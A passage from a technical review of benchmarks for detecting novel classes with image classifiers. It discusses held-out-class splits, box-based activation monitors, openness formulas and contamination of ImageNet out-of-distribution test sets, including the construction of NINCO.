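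Across the five ImageNet groups, MSP's gain is smaller where the classifier is less accurate. A classifier that often confuses one known spider with another is presumably unsure about many known spiders, so low confidence is weak evidence that a spider is new. For some held-out classes, the monitor did little or no better than guessing. With ambulances held out, MSP scored 11.1% and ODIN 9.5%, against 10% for guessing. With the spider *Argiope aurantia* held out, MSP scored 13.0% against 16.7% for guessing, so the classifier tended to be more confident about the new spider than about the ones it had learned. The test sets have only 50 images per class, but the three runs for this spider differed by well under a percentage point.

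### Bias that survives splitting

Ahmed and Courville noticed that even within one dataset, photos of ringneck snakes usually show them in someone's hand, because the snakes are small, and photos of race cars usually show them on a track. If ringneck snakes are the held-out class, a monitor could score well by reacting to the fingers instead of the snake.

The published scores show little sign of this. MSP reached 20.2% on ringneck snakes against an average of 18.6% for all snakes, and 22.5% on race cars against 21.5% for all cars. Both differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. ODIN did better on race cars, at 27.1% against 22.5%, but its results also varied by about 4 points between runs. Other monitors might use such cues more, and the labels alone can't rule that out.

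Ahmed and Courville hold out each class in turn because a single fixed split might put several photographic biases on one side, which would favour monitors that exploit those biases over monitors that respond to the objects. Rotating the missing class keeps any single bias from dominating the average. The biases remain in the images, though, and if most classes have one, the average includes them all.

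Fixed splits can also differ greatly in difficulty. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2022) reports results on four splits of CIFAR-10, each with five normal classes and five anomalous ones. The paper's own detector, which uses no unknown images in training, had AUROCs of 80.9%, 84.4%, 90.6% and 93.0% on the four splits. This may be because the two harder splits separate cats from dogs and automobiles from trucks, so the detector has to tell an unknown class from a similar known one. The two easier splits keep both pairs together. Five of the six methods compared scored higher on both easier splits than on either harder one. A researcher who used only one split could therefore report an AUROC up to 12 points higher or lower depending on which split they chose.

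### Classes that a classifier may be unable to notice

The main objection to holding out classes is that some of them may be undetectable. A classifier is trained only to separate its known classes. If a held-out class differs from a known one only in features that don't help with this, the network's activations may be the same for both, and no monitor that relies on those activations can tell them apart.

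Li and colleagues demonstrate this with CIFAR-10. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it told apart with 95% accuracy, and tested it on dogs. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks does not require any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the activations for the two animals almost entirely overlapped. Their monitor used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's activations e(x) lie from the nearest class average μ_c, allowing for the spread Σ of the training data:

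d(x) = min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Its AUROC on dogs was 53.7%. In a second example, a small network trained on automobiles and trucks classified dogs as trucks with the same confidence it had for real trucks, so MSP can't work there either. Networks with two or three known classes are extreme cases, because nine classes force a network to learn more distinctions, but the low automobile score suggests that nine are not always enough.

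Long and colleagues turn the same idea into a definition. In their simplest case, the images of each known class form a round cloud in the input space, centred on a point μᵢ. The semantic difference space is the set of directions that separate these centres:

S = span(μ₁ − μ₂, μ₂ − μ₃, …, μₖ₋₁ − μₖ)

With k known classes, S has at most k − 1 dimensions. Everything at right angles to it is what they call the covariate space. They then show that a linear classifier stops responding to the covariate space as training goes on. For the weight Wᵢⱼ that connects direction j in that space to class i, the gradient of the training loss is

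Cov(pᵢ, xⱼ) + λWᵢⱼ

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i, xⱼ is the input along direction j, and λ is the strength of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The proof assumes that the covariance never has the opposite sign to the weight, which is plausible because a positive weight makes pᵢ rise with xⱼ. Both terms then push the weight towards zero, and nothing pushes back because xⱼ carries no information about the label.

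In an experiment with artificial data, MSP detected a nearby unknown class better than a distant one. The four known classes have their centres at (±2, ±2, 2, 2), so only the first two coordinates separate them. An unknown class centred at (2, 2, −2, −2) is 5.7 units from the nearest known centre, but MSP's AUROC for telling those two classes apart is 50.5%. For an unknown class centred at (0, 2, 2, 2), only 2 units from the same known centre, the AUROC is 78.4% because the two differ in the first coordinate, which the classifier uses.

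The effect also appears in photographs. Long and colleagues treated 100 of ImageNet's dog breeds as known and 26 as unknown. They trained one network with the 100 breeds as separate classes and another with all of them in a single class, "dog", alongside 99 classes of other things. On the unknown breeds, MSP's AUROC was 74.0% with separate breeds and 51.4% with the single dog class. Most of the 15 methods tested exceeded 70% with separate breeds, but none exceeded 53.0% with the single class. The test images were identical, so the labels used in training largely determined whether a new breed was detectable.

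Deep networks don't follow the theory exactly. The theory implies that a converged object classifier should ignore drawing style, but MSP detected line drawings of known objects with an AUROC of 80.4%. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs rest on simplifying assumptions and that training may make a network sensitive to features it doesn't need to predict the labels.

### Undetected or undetectable

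A monitor can score low because the network lacks the information or because the monitor fails to use it. Both papers use a probe to tell which. The probe is a simple linear classifier trained on the network's activations for known and unknown images together. A real monitor doesn't have those unknown images, so the probe's score is a rough ceiling. On SSB-hard, a difficult set of unknown classes for ImageNet classifiers, Long and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 96.8%, while the best of ten monitors reached 77.2%, so most of the failure there was avoidable in principle. That ceiling may be too high, though, because the probe can pick up differences in source as well as class. It also separated corrupted photographs of known classes from clean ones at 98.7%.

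Li and colleagues explain that monitors fall so far short because only a few directions in a network's activations separate a given unknown set from the known images, and the rest add noise to any distance measure. When they kept only the most useful directions, the Mahalanobis monitor's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one unknown set made detection worse on others, and a developer without unknown images can't tell which to keep.

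Neither paper applies a probe to Ahmed and Courville's ten classifiers, so it remains unknown how much of the automobile failure is unavoidable. Ahmed and Courville do show that changing the training can raise the limit on detection. They trained the same networks to also predict how far an image had been rotated, which should encourage attention to shape. Average precision with MSP rose from 34.92% to 40.22%, and from 38% to 53% for cats, without any images of the missing class. Automobiles improved only from 14% to 17%. Better accuracy alone does not have this effect. Hiding a random patch near the centre of each training image raised accuracy from 96.03% to 96.27% but did not improve average precision, which was 34.41%.

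Much broader training can help far more. In an appendix, *Exposing Outlier Exposure* holds out one of 30 ImageNet classes at a time and tests CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, among other methods. CLIP received the names of the 29 known classes and the phrase "a photo of something", and the monitor measured how well each image matched that phrase. When volcano was the held-out class, CLIP's AUROC was 99.6%, compared with 51.3% for a method trained only on the known images. However, CLIP's training had almost certainly included pictures of volcanoes, so only the name of the class was held out.

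The two papers on undetectable classes disagree about what to change. Long and colleagues want benchmark builders to choose unknown classes that differ from the known ones within the semantic difference space, and to treat results on other classes with caution. Li and colleagues fault the monitors instead, because a dog plainly differs from a truck and a classifier trained only on cars and trucks is poorly suited to detecting that difference. Long and colleagues' advice makes sense for comparing two scoring rules on one fixed classifier, since no rule can recover information that the network has discarded. But in a test of whether a system is safe to use, leaving out such classes would raise the score without preventing any mistakes, because a self-driving car could still meet an unfamiliar vehicle that its classifier can't detect as unknown.

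## Training on some of the classes: the box monitor and random splits

Ahmed and Courville always train their classifiers on nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Other researchers withhold more. Some vary the number of known classes step by step, while others fix it, usually at six, and draw the classes at random. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) varied the number to test a monitor that stores the range of activations each known class produced in training.

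### How the box monitor works

The monitor uses the activations of a layer near the network's output. Henzinger and colleagues assume that these activations are similar for images of the same class and differ between classes. If the layer has d neurons, each image's activations are the coordinates of a point in d dimensions. Building the monitor takes three steps for each known class.

1. Run the class's training images through the finished network and record the layer's activations, leaving out any image that the network misclassifies.
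2. Group the recorded points into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm, adding clusters until the fit stops improving by more than a set amount.
3. Enclose each cluster in the smallest box that contains it, by storing the lowest and highest value of every neuron.

At run time, the network first predicts the class of a new image. The monitor accepts the prediction if the image's activations lie inside one of that class's boxes and rejects it otherwise. If the monitor covers several layers, the activations must lie inside one of the class's boxes at every layer. The check takes less than a millisecond per image on a laptop.

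The paper illustrates this with a tiny network that takes two numbers, a and b, as input. The two neurons in the monitored layer have activations that fit

v₁ = max(0, −0.2a + 0.8b)

v₂ = max(0, 0.3a + 0.6b)

There are nine training points in two classes, here called A and B.

| Class | Input (a, b) | Activations (v₁, v₂) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.30, 0.45) |
| A | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.38, 0.51) |
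| A | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.40, 0.48) |
| A | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| B | (0.7, 0.2) | (0.02, 0.33) |
| B | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.04, 0.30) |
| B | (0.7, 0.1) | (0, 0.27) |
| B | (0.8, 0.1) | (0, 0.30) |
| B | (0.9, 0.2) | (0, 0.39) |

With one cluster per class, A's box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 in v₁ and from 0.45 to 0.51 in v₂. B's box runs from 0 to 0.04 in v₁ and from 0.27 to 0.39 in v₂.

A new input, (0.4, 0.3), has activations v₁ = −0.08 + 0.24 = 0.16 and v₂ = 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.30. v₂ is within the range of B's box, but v₁ is too high for B's box and too low for A's. The monitor therefore rejects the input whichever class the network predicts.

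The input (1.2, 0) shows how the monitor can fail. It lies outside the range of the training points, but its activations are (0, 0.36), which is inside B's box. Its v₁ was −0.24, far lower than for any training point, before the max function turned it into 0. If the network predicts B, the monitor accepts the input. No monitor that reads only this layer could do better, because the max function has discarded the negative value. Li and colleagues demonstrated the same loss of information with cats and dogs.

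A box gives only a yes or a no, so it can't rank images by novelty, which AUROC requires. Henzinger and colleagues suggest enlarging the boxes to trade missed detections against false alarms. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with five known and five unknown classes, enlarging them by a factor of 0.09 removed all false alarms. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), in *Into the Unknown*, replace the yes or no with a distance. For a cluster with centre c and a box of half-width rᵢ along neuron i, the distance of a point p is

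d(p) = max over i of |cᵢ − pᵢ| / rᵢ

and the monitor uses the nearest cluster of the predicted class. The point (0.16, 0.30) is at a distance of 6.0 from class A and 7.4 from class B, well above the initial threshold of 1.

### From two known classes to all but one

To test the box monitor, Henzinger and colleagues took a dataset with n classes, trained a network on the first k of them, and ran the network and monitor on test images of all n. They repeated this for every k from 2 to n − 1, so a dataset with ten classes needed eight networks. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and a set of images of German traffic signs.

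| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 98–99% | 91–99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 99% | 71–95% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 98–99% | 88–97% |

The ranges cover the networks trained on different numbers of classes.

For comparison, they rejected predictions whose softmax probability fell below a threshold α of 0.9 or 0.99. The highest of k probabilities can't be less than 1/k, so they also tried a rescaled threshold:

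1/k + α(1 − 1/k)

With α = 0.9, this gives 0.95 for two known classes and 0.91 for nine. Even so, the softmax thresholds did poorly when few classes were known. On Fashion-MNIST, with three known classes and one unknown, the network tended to assign nearly all the probability to one or two classes, for unknown images as well as known ones. The authors judged the boxes effective at detecting new classes, and adding a softmax threshold brought no clear improvement.

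Each monitor in the comparison ran at one or two fixed settings with different false-alarm rates, so a higher detection rate may only reflect a stricter setting. For the traffic signs, which had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, the boxes didn't cover enough of the normal variation, so the authors used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

They also built a version of the monitor from both the training images and the test images of known classes, to imitate a monitor built from enough data. This version necessarily raised no false alarms, because a box monitor never rejects an image used to build it. Its detection rate often barely changed, so in those cases the larger boxes did not accept many more wrong predictions.

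Each test takes the first k classes in a fixed order as the known ones, so the results could depend on that order. Henzinger and colleagues state that further experiments showed no significant correlation between the order and the monitor's performance, but they give no figures. In CIFAR-10, the order starts with airplane and automobile and ends with ship and truck. Automobiles are therefore known and trucks unknown in all eight tests, and trucks are the only unknown class when nine classes are known. Ahmed and Courville's MSP monitor did far worse on held-out trucks than on held-out deer, so the choice of the last class would matter for that monitor at least.

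A larger problem is that each value of k requires a new classifier. Going from two known CIFAR-10 classes to nine makes the classification task harder and cuts the share of unknown images in the test from 80% to 10%. Test accuracy varies from 71% to 95% across the networks. If the monitor's results change with k, the cause could be the monitor, the classifier or the mix of test images, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

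### New classes or wrong predictions

The way Henzinger and colleagues count successes makes this even harder, because they count a rejection as correct whenever the network's prediction was wrong, even if the image shows a known class. Yet their paper describes finding mistakes on known classes as a separate task.

The effect depends heavily on k. Suppose the CIFAR-10 network with two known classes is 95% accurate and the one with nine is 71% accurate, which are the two ends of the reported range.

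| Known classes | Known images misclassified | Unknown images | Share of wrong predictions due to unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 8,000 | 99% |
| 9 | 2,610 | 1,000 | 28% |

The test measures almost only the detection of new classes when the classifier knows two classes. With nine known classes, a monitor that caught every mistake on those classes but accepted every truck would still score 72%.

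Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should detect wrong predictions, as Dang and colleagues do. Their ideal monitor accepts an image x exactly when the predicted class f(x) equals the true class Ω(x). By this standard, a perfect detector of unknown classes would never raise a false alarm, because a prediction for an unknown class is always wrong, but it would accept every mistake on a known class. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector on nine pairs of datasets with two networks each, and in the median test it missed more than 7% of the wrong predictions.

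That figure depends on how many unknown images the test contains. One of their CIFAR-10 networks is 93.7% accurate, so it makes 630 mistakes on the 10,000 known test images. If the test adds 10,000 unknown images, a perfect detector of new classes misses those 630 of the 10,630 wrong predictions, or 6%. With only 100 unknown images, it misses 630 of 730, or 86%. Where new classes are rare, most of a classifier's mistakes are on known classes, so the case for targeting errors is stronger than it appears from the 7%.

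The target also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in 54 tests covering new classes, corrupted images and deliberately manipulated images. The box monitor caught the largest share of wrong predictions, but it did not stand out in the same way when the target was unfamiliar images. A single misclassified training image can stretch a box a long way, because the box depends only on the most extreme values. Leaving misclassified images out when building the boxes raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while 68% of rejections were correct either way.

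The detection of new classes is still worth measuring separately, because a new class can call for a different response than a mistake between known classes. In the system that Lukina and colleagues describe, a person supplies the correct label for each rejected image. Once enough images of a new class have arrived, the system trains the network to recognise it. If the network already knows cats and dogs and mistakes one for the other, the label needs correcting, but there is no new class to learn.

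A paper can report both results instead of choosing one. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) reports both for a monitor that clusters activations like the box monitor but fits a bell curve to each neuron, which makes it less sensitive to extreme values. Set to accept 90% of correctly classified known images on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the monitor rejected 21.7% of misclassified known images, 20.0% of CIFAR-100 images and 39.0% of traffic signs. It was about equally weak at catching ordinary mistakes and new everyday objects, rejecting both only about twice as often as correct predictions.

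### Six known classes drawn at random

In *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018) set out the protocol that many later papers on open-set recognition follow. They choose six of a dataset's ten classes at random as known and average the AUROCs over five such splits. They report the classifier's accuracy on the known classes separately, so ordinary mistakes don't count as detections of new classes.

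Their own method generates artificial images that resemble the known classes but belong to none of them, and trains the classifier to put these in an extra "unknown" class. In the table, the number after ± is the standard deviation over the five draws.

| Dataset | MSP, AUROC | Neal and colleagues' method, AUROC | Accuracy of the MSP classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% ± 0.6 | 98.8% ± 0.4 | 99.5% ± 0.2 |
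| SVHN | 88.6% ± 1.4 | 91.0% ± 1.0 | 94.7% ± 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7% ± 3.8 | 69.9% ± 3.8 | 80.1% ± 3.2 |

Results on digits vary little between draws, but on CIFAR-10 their standard deviation is 3.8 points, which is more than the new method's gain of 2.2. An average over five draws then has a standard error of 3.8/√5 = 1.7 points. If two papers test the same monitor on different random draws, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.7 = 2.4 points, so a gain of 2.2 points between papers could easily be due to chance. Comparing two methods on the same draws is much safer, because a hard draw lowers both scores.

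There are 210 ways to choose six of ten classes, so five draws cover only a small part of them. Some of the variation probably comes from similar pairs of classes. The four fixed CIFAR-10 splits discussed earlier suggest that a test tends to be harder when it separates cats from dogs or automobiles from trucks. A random draw of six classes separates any given pair 53% of the time. Only 46 of the 210 possible draws separate neither pair, and about three in ten sets of five random draws will include none of those 46.

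Yue, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Zero-Shot and Open-Set Visual Recognition*, warn that an average over five random splits can hide a large variance, so they list the classes in every split and give the result for each. In their first CIFAR-10 split, cats are known and dogs are unknown. In their second, both are unknown, while automobiles and trucks are both known. Their method beat the alternatives in all five splits, which is better evidence than a small lead in the average because a single lucky split can't explain it. Publishing the splits also lets other researchers reuse them. *Open-set Recognition via Augmentation-based Similarity Learning*, for example, uses the splits that Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2020) published in *Class Anchor Clustering*.

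Using the same protocol doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Miller and colleagues train networks to gather each known class around a fixed point, and compare their results with figures from earlier papers. On CIFAR-10, their method scores 80.1% ± 3.0 and the best earlier one 80.7% ± 3.9, a difference too small to rank the two. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, their method scores 76.0% ± 1.5 and the best earlier one 60.8% ± 1.7, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

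However, Neal and colleagues shrank the TinyImageNet photographs to 32 × 32 pixels, while Miller and colleagues describe theirs as 64 × 64. Miller and colleagues trained the same network with three other methods, and these also scored between 71.7% and 76.5%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from something in the shared setup, perhaps the larger images.

### Openness

Researchers often describe the difficulty of a split by its openness, which compares the number of known classes with the number in the test. Miller and colleagues write it as

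openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (target classes + test classes))

Training classes are those the classifier learned, target classes are those it should recognise in the test, and test classes are all the classes in the test, known and unknown. For six known classes out of ten, openness is

1 − √(2 × 6 / (6 + 10)) = 1 − √0.75 = 13.4%

Openness is 0 if the test contains no unknown classes. In the box monitor's tests on ten-class datasets, openness falls from 42.3% with two known classes to 2.7% with nine.

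Papers use different formulas for openness, so a figure is hard to interpret without its formula. Neal and colleagues use 1 − √(known classes / test classes), which gives 22.5% for the same split of six known classes out of ten. *SphOR* (2025) also uses this shorter formula. It still reports results on these tests but calls them "legacy" benchmarks.

CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 test monitors at higher openness, meaning with more unknown classes relative to known ones. Neal and colleagues train on CIFAR-10's four non-animal classes (airplane, automobile, ship and truck) and take 10 or 50 animal classes from CIFAR-100 as unknowns. Because the unknown classes are all animals, none of them overlaps with the known classes. These are merged benchmarks, since the unknown images come from a second dataset, but researchers usually report them alongside the splits.

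The next table sets openness, by Miller and colleagues' formula, against the AUROC of MSP.

| Test | Known classes | Unknown classes | Openness | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | 4 | 13.4% | 97.8% |
| SVHN | 6 | 4 | 13.4% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 13.4% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 33.3% | 81.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 57.4% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 62.9% | 80.5% |

Openness is a poor guide to difficulty here. Three tests with the same openness differ by 30 points, and CIFAR+10 is much easier than the CIFAR-10 split despite being more open. Openness depends only on the number of classes, but telling animals from vehicles is easier than telling a dog from a cat. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that visual similarity also matters, and later benchmarks measure how closely the unknown classes resemble the known ones.

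There is also a mathematical reason why adding unknown classes need not lower AUROC. Since AUROC is an average over pairs of images, the overall figure for m unknown classes with equally many test images is the average of the figures for the separate classes:

AUROC = (AUROC₁ + AUROC₂ + … + AUROCₘ) / m

Adding forty animal classes changes this average only if they are easier or harder to detect than the first ten. The AUROC of MSP falls by only 1.1 points from CIFAR+10 to CIFAR+50.

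Measures that depend on the share of unknown images behave differently. Yue and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the known classes and one "unknown" class. For an ordinary softmax classifier, it falls from 77.8% on CIFAR+10 to 66.0% on CIFAR+50. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so on the full test sets the unknown share rises from 20% to 56%. Even if the monitor accepts the same proportion of unknown images, more of them are then assigned to known classes, which lowers precision for those classes.

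Schlachter, Liao and Yang (2019), in *Open-Set Recognition Using Intra-Class Splitting*, varied openness without changing the number of known classes, which avoids one of the problems in the box monitor's test. They trained on six CIFAR-10 classes and added to the test 20, 30, 50 or 100 unknown classes from CIFAR-100, or 200 from TinyImageNet. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of known images classified correctly and the share of unknown images rejected. All three methods they compared stayed stable as openness rose, as one would expect, since balanced accuracy weights the two groups equally whatever their size. The TinyImageNet result is less reliable because some of that dataset's classes may be among the six known ones.

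The five draws on CIFAR+50 are nearly the same test repeated, so the small spread between their results is no evidence that a monitor would do equally well on other classes. Miller and colleagues list three methods with a standard deviation of 0.0 points on CIFAR+50, compared with 0.2 to 1.2 for the same methods on CIFAR+10. The four known classes are the same in every CIFAR+50 draw, and there is hardly any choice of unknown ones. *Open-set Recognition via Augmentation-based Similarity Learning* (2022) describes the 50 unknown classes as all of CIFAR-100's animals, and the first two CIFAR+50 splits that Yue and colleagues list have 49 of their 50 unknown classes in common.

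## ImageNet tested against other photograph collections

*Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) surveys 63 papers from 2015 to 2021, 87% of which used CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel pictures. The usual test with larger photographs treats all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, the standard version of ImageNet, as known and takes its unknown images from other photograph collections. This avoids shrinking the photographs to CIFAR-10's size, but many of the "unknown" images turn out to show ImageNet classes.

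### Choosing unknown classes by name

Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, assembled four unknown sets that many later papers adopted. They searched existing collections for classes missing from ImageNet's list, and used one collection, Textures, in full. The table gives their results for MSP.

| Unknown set | What it shows | Images | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 110 plant species | 10,000 | 87.6% | 63.7% |
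| SUN | 50 kinds of scene, mostly natural | 10,000 | 78.3% | 80.0% |
| Places | 50 kinds of scene, mostly natural | 10,000 | 76.8% | 81.4% |
| Textures | 47 patterns, such as stripes | 5,640 | 74.5% | 82.7% |

SUN and Places are nearly the same test. Huang and Li chose 50 class names from each, and 38 appear in both lists, so an average over the four sets counts natural scenery twice.

MSP becomes less reliable as the number of known classes grows. When Huang and Li increased the number of ImageNet classes used for training from 50 to 1,000, its average FPR@95 rose from 17.3% to 76.9%. Their own method, MOS, sorts the classes into eight broad groups, such as animals and plants, and adds an "others" class to each group. An image counts as novel if "others" gets a high probability in every group. MOS lowered the average FPR@95 to 40.0%. On Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, however, which used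 a different network, MOS had a lower AUROC than MSP on both near unknowns (72.9% against 76.0%) and far ones (82.8% against 85.2%).

Zhang and colleagues keep iNaturalist and Textures as far unknowns, leave out both scene collections and add OpenImage-O, a varied set that human labellers checked against ImageNet's classes. Their near unknowns are NINCO, a hand-checked set described below, and SSB-hard, which comes from the larger collection behind ImageNet-1k. They had separated near from far by content for CIFAR-10, but ImageNet's classes are too varied for that, so they sorted the sets by how well monitors performed on them. Because the near sets were chosen for being hard, lower scores on them are not evidence that resemblance makes a class hard to detect.

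### Different labels, same objects

Recalcati and colleagues conclude that matching classes by exact name underestimates the overlap between collections. They gave ImageNet photographs to a scene classifier trained on Places, which labeled an "alp" as a mountain and a "mountain tent" as a campsite. A test that compares only the names would count both ImageNet classes as unknown, yet most users would accept both answers.

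Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, distinguish two kinds of contamination. In categorical contamination, the whole unknown class overlaps with a known one, as a synonym or a broader or narrower term. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay". The Places class "lagoon" falls under ImageNet's "seashore" and "lakeshore", and photographs in "underwater" mostly show coral reefs or scuba divers, which are both ImageNet classes.

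Incidental contamination occurs when a photograph labelled as an unknown class also shows an object from an ImageNet class, so comparing labels cannot find it. For example, airplanes appear in pictures labelled "sky", plates lie next to table knives, and the stripes in the Textures class "striped" often belong to a zebra.

Even categorical overlap is hard to remove automatically. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, so a program can exclude any class above or below a known one. But WordNet does not place "police dog" above or below any other dog class, even though most photographs with that label show German shepherds, which are an ImageNet class.

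### An audit of the test images

Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 random images from each of the commonly used unknown sets and looked for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They excluded unclear images from the count, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample. The table shows the contamination they found in seven of the sets.

| Unknown set | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
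| Species (plants, animals and fungi) | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

With 400 images per set, the figure for Places is accurate to within about 5 percentage points. The audit did not include SUN, but SUN shares most of its class names with Places, including "hayfield" and "corn field", so its contamination is probably similar.

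Removing the obviously overlapping classes helps only a little. Other researchers had already dropped four classes from Textures (bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled), but 20.0% of the remaining images still showed known classes.

The percentages depend on a strict definition, since Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as known if it contains any ImageNet object, even in the background. One example is a photograph of a flying fox, an unknown animal, with oranges behind it. A classifier that answers "orange" has named something in the picture, but a user who wanted to identify the animal would still have preferred a warning. Counting only the main subject would lower the contamination figures, though classes such as "hayfield" would remain a problem.

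In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues used TinyImageNet as an unknown set for CIFAR-100 and removed 2,502 of its 10,000 test images because they showed CIFAR-100 classes. They also described their unknown sets for ImageNet as carefully curated, but the audit later found contamination of 57% in one of those sets, Species, and 20% in another, ImageNet-O.

Contaminated sets are still in use. *COSTARR (2025)*, which proposes another monitor, tests on Textures for variety and warns readers not to over-interpret the results.

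### What contamination does to a score

Suppose a share c of the "unknown" images show known classes, and the monitor accepts 95% of these, as it does with other known images. If it accepts a share f of the truly unknown images, the measured result is

FPR@95 = (1 − c) × f + 0.95c

With f at 10% and c at 50%, this gives 5% + 47.5% = 52.5%, so a monitor that catches nine out of ten unknown images appears to miss more than half. If Yang and colleagues had left the 2,502 overlapping images in TinyImageNet, the same monitor would have appeared to miss 31%.

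The next table applies the formula to the contamination that the audit found.

| Unknown set | Measured FPR@95 if the true figure is 0% | Measured FPR@95 if the true figure is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2% | 12% |
| OpenImage-O | 5% | 14% |
| Textures | 24% | 32% |
| SSB-hard | 40% | 45% |
| Species | 54% | 58% |
| Places | 57% | 61% |

Contamination also shrinks the differences between monitors. On Places, a monitor that accepts no unknown images and one that accepts 10% of them score only 4 points apart.

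By itself the formula never changes which monitor comes first, because it adds the same 0.95c to every score. The order can change when monitors treat the contaminated images differently. If a monitor accepts a share a of them, the measured figure becomes (1 − c) × f + c × a. Take two monitors on a set that is half contaminated:

- The first accepts 10% of unknown images. It recognises known objects even in the background and accepts 95% of the images that contain them. It scores 5% + 47.5% = 52.5%.
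- The second accepts 30% of unknown images. It often overlooks known objects and accepts only 60% of the images that contain them. It scores 15% + 30% = 45%.

The second monitor appears better even though it misses three times as many unknown images. If contamination were 5%, the scores would be 14% and 32%, which would rank the monitors correctly.

Bitterwolf and colleagues give real examples of this. In a photograph of an empty desert road, a vision transformer, a strong network, confidently identified the pole beside the road. Pole is an ImageNet class, but the test counted accepting the image as an error. An older network, ResNet-50, did not recognise anything with confidence, so its monitor rejected the image, and the test counted that as correct.

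They also measured the effect on two monitors attached to a vision transformer. Removing the contaminated images from their Species sample lowered FPR@95 by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination had therefore made the Mahalanobis monitor's advantage over MSP look about 7 points smaller on each set.

Huang and Li's results show that some monitors do reject many contaminated images. On Places, MOS had an FPR@95 of 49.5% and an AUROC of 89.1%. A monitor that ranked contaminated images like ordinary known ones, but was otherwise perfect, would do worse, with an FPR@95 of 57% and an AUROC of about 70%. It would rank a contaminated image as more novel than an ordinary ImageNet photograph only half the time. To reach 89.1%, MOS must have done so in at least about 80% of comparisons. The known objects may be too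 small or too far in the background for MOS to detect, or MOS may be responding to the scenery or to the way Places photographs look. In any of these cases, part of its good score comes from rejecting images that show known classes.

Contamination also grows with the number of known classes, since a photograph of hay counts as contamination only if the classifier has learned "hay". This could explain some of the rise in MSP's FPR@95 between 50 and 1,000 classes, but not most of it, because FPR@95 still rose by 42 points on the iNaturalist plants, which contain almost no known classes.

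### How NINCO was built

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that someone must look at every image to build a clean and difficult unknown set, because a program that could filter the images reliably could already do the job the monitor is being tested on. Their set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), contains 5,879 images in 64 classes.

1. They chose candidate classes from existing collections and websites. Species supplied 35 of the 64, a food dataset supplied seven, and the rest came from sources such as Places and Flickr.
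2. They compared each candidate with WordNet's definitions, biological classifications and Wikipedia, and rejected it if it fitted any of the names that ImageNet gives a class. Sumatran orangutans, for example, had to go. The scientific name in ImageNet's orangutan class refers only to the Bornean species, but the class also lists plain "orangutan". Northern elephant seals could stay, because they are not sea lions.
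3. They inspected every image themselves and removed it if a known object was even partly visible, if they were unsure, or if the unknown object was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks. To help them remember 1,000 classes, they displayed a vision transformer's top five predictions beside each image.

The third step may have a weakness, because known objects that the vision transformer missed were also easier for the reviewers to miss. The classes are also not a random sample of what a classifier might encounter, since the authors wanted varied and difficult ones. They recommend reporting a result for each class alongside the average.

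Results vary widely between individual classes. A vision transformer with a Mahalanobis monitor had the lowest average FPR@95 of all the combinations tested, but it accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often mistook for sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it confused with bagels. The seal photographs contain enough information for a better result, since a similar network that had learned "fur seal" as a class identified 92% of them correctly.

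Bitterwolf and colleagues add 17 sets of simple artificial images, which they call unit tests. A monitor fails a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images. On one network, the Mahalanobis monitor accepted every plain black, white and grey image, while MSP accepted none. A covered or broken camera could produce such images, and an average over natural photographs would not reveal that the monitor accepts them.

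NINCO removes contamination but is still a merged benchmark. *Fi-ImageNet-1k (2026)* points out that NINCO's unknown images come from outside ImageNet's own collection process, so a monitor can still score better by detecting differences in source. *ICONIC-444 (2026)* is a different kind of clean test, with 3.1 million images from an industrial setting.

### Known classes in unfamiliar images

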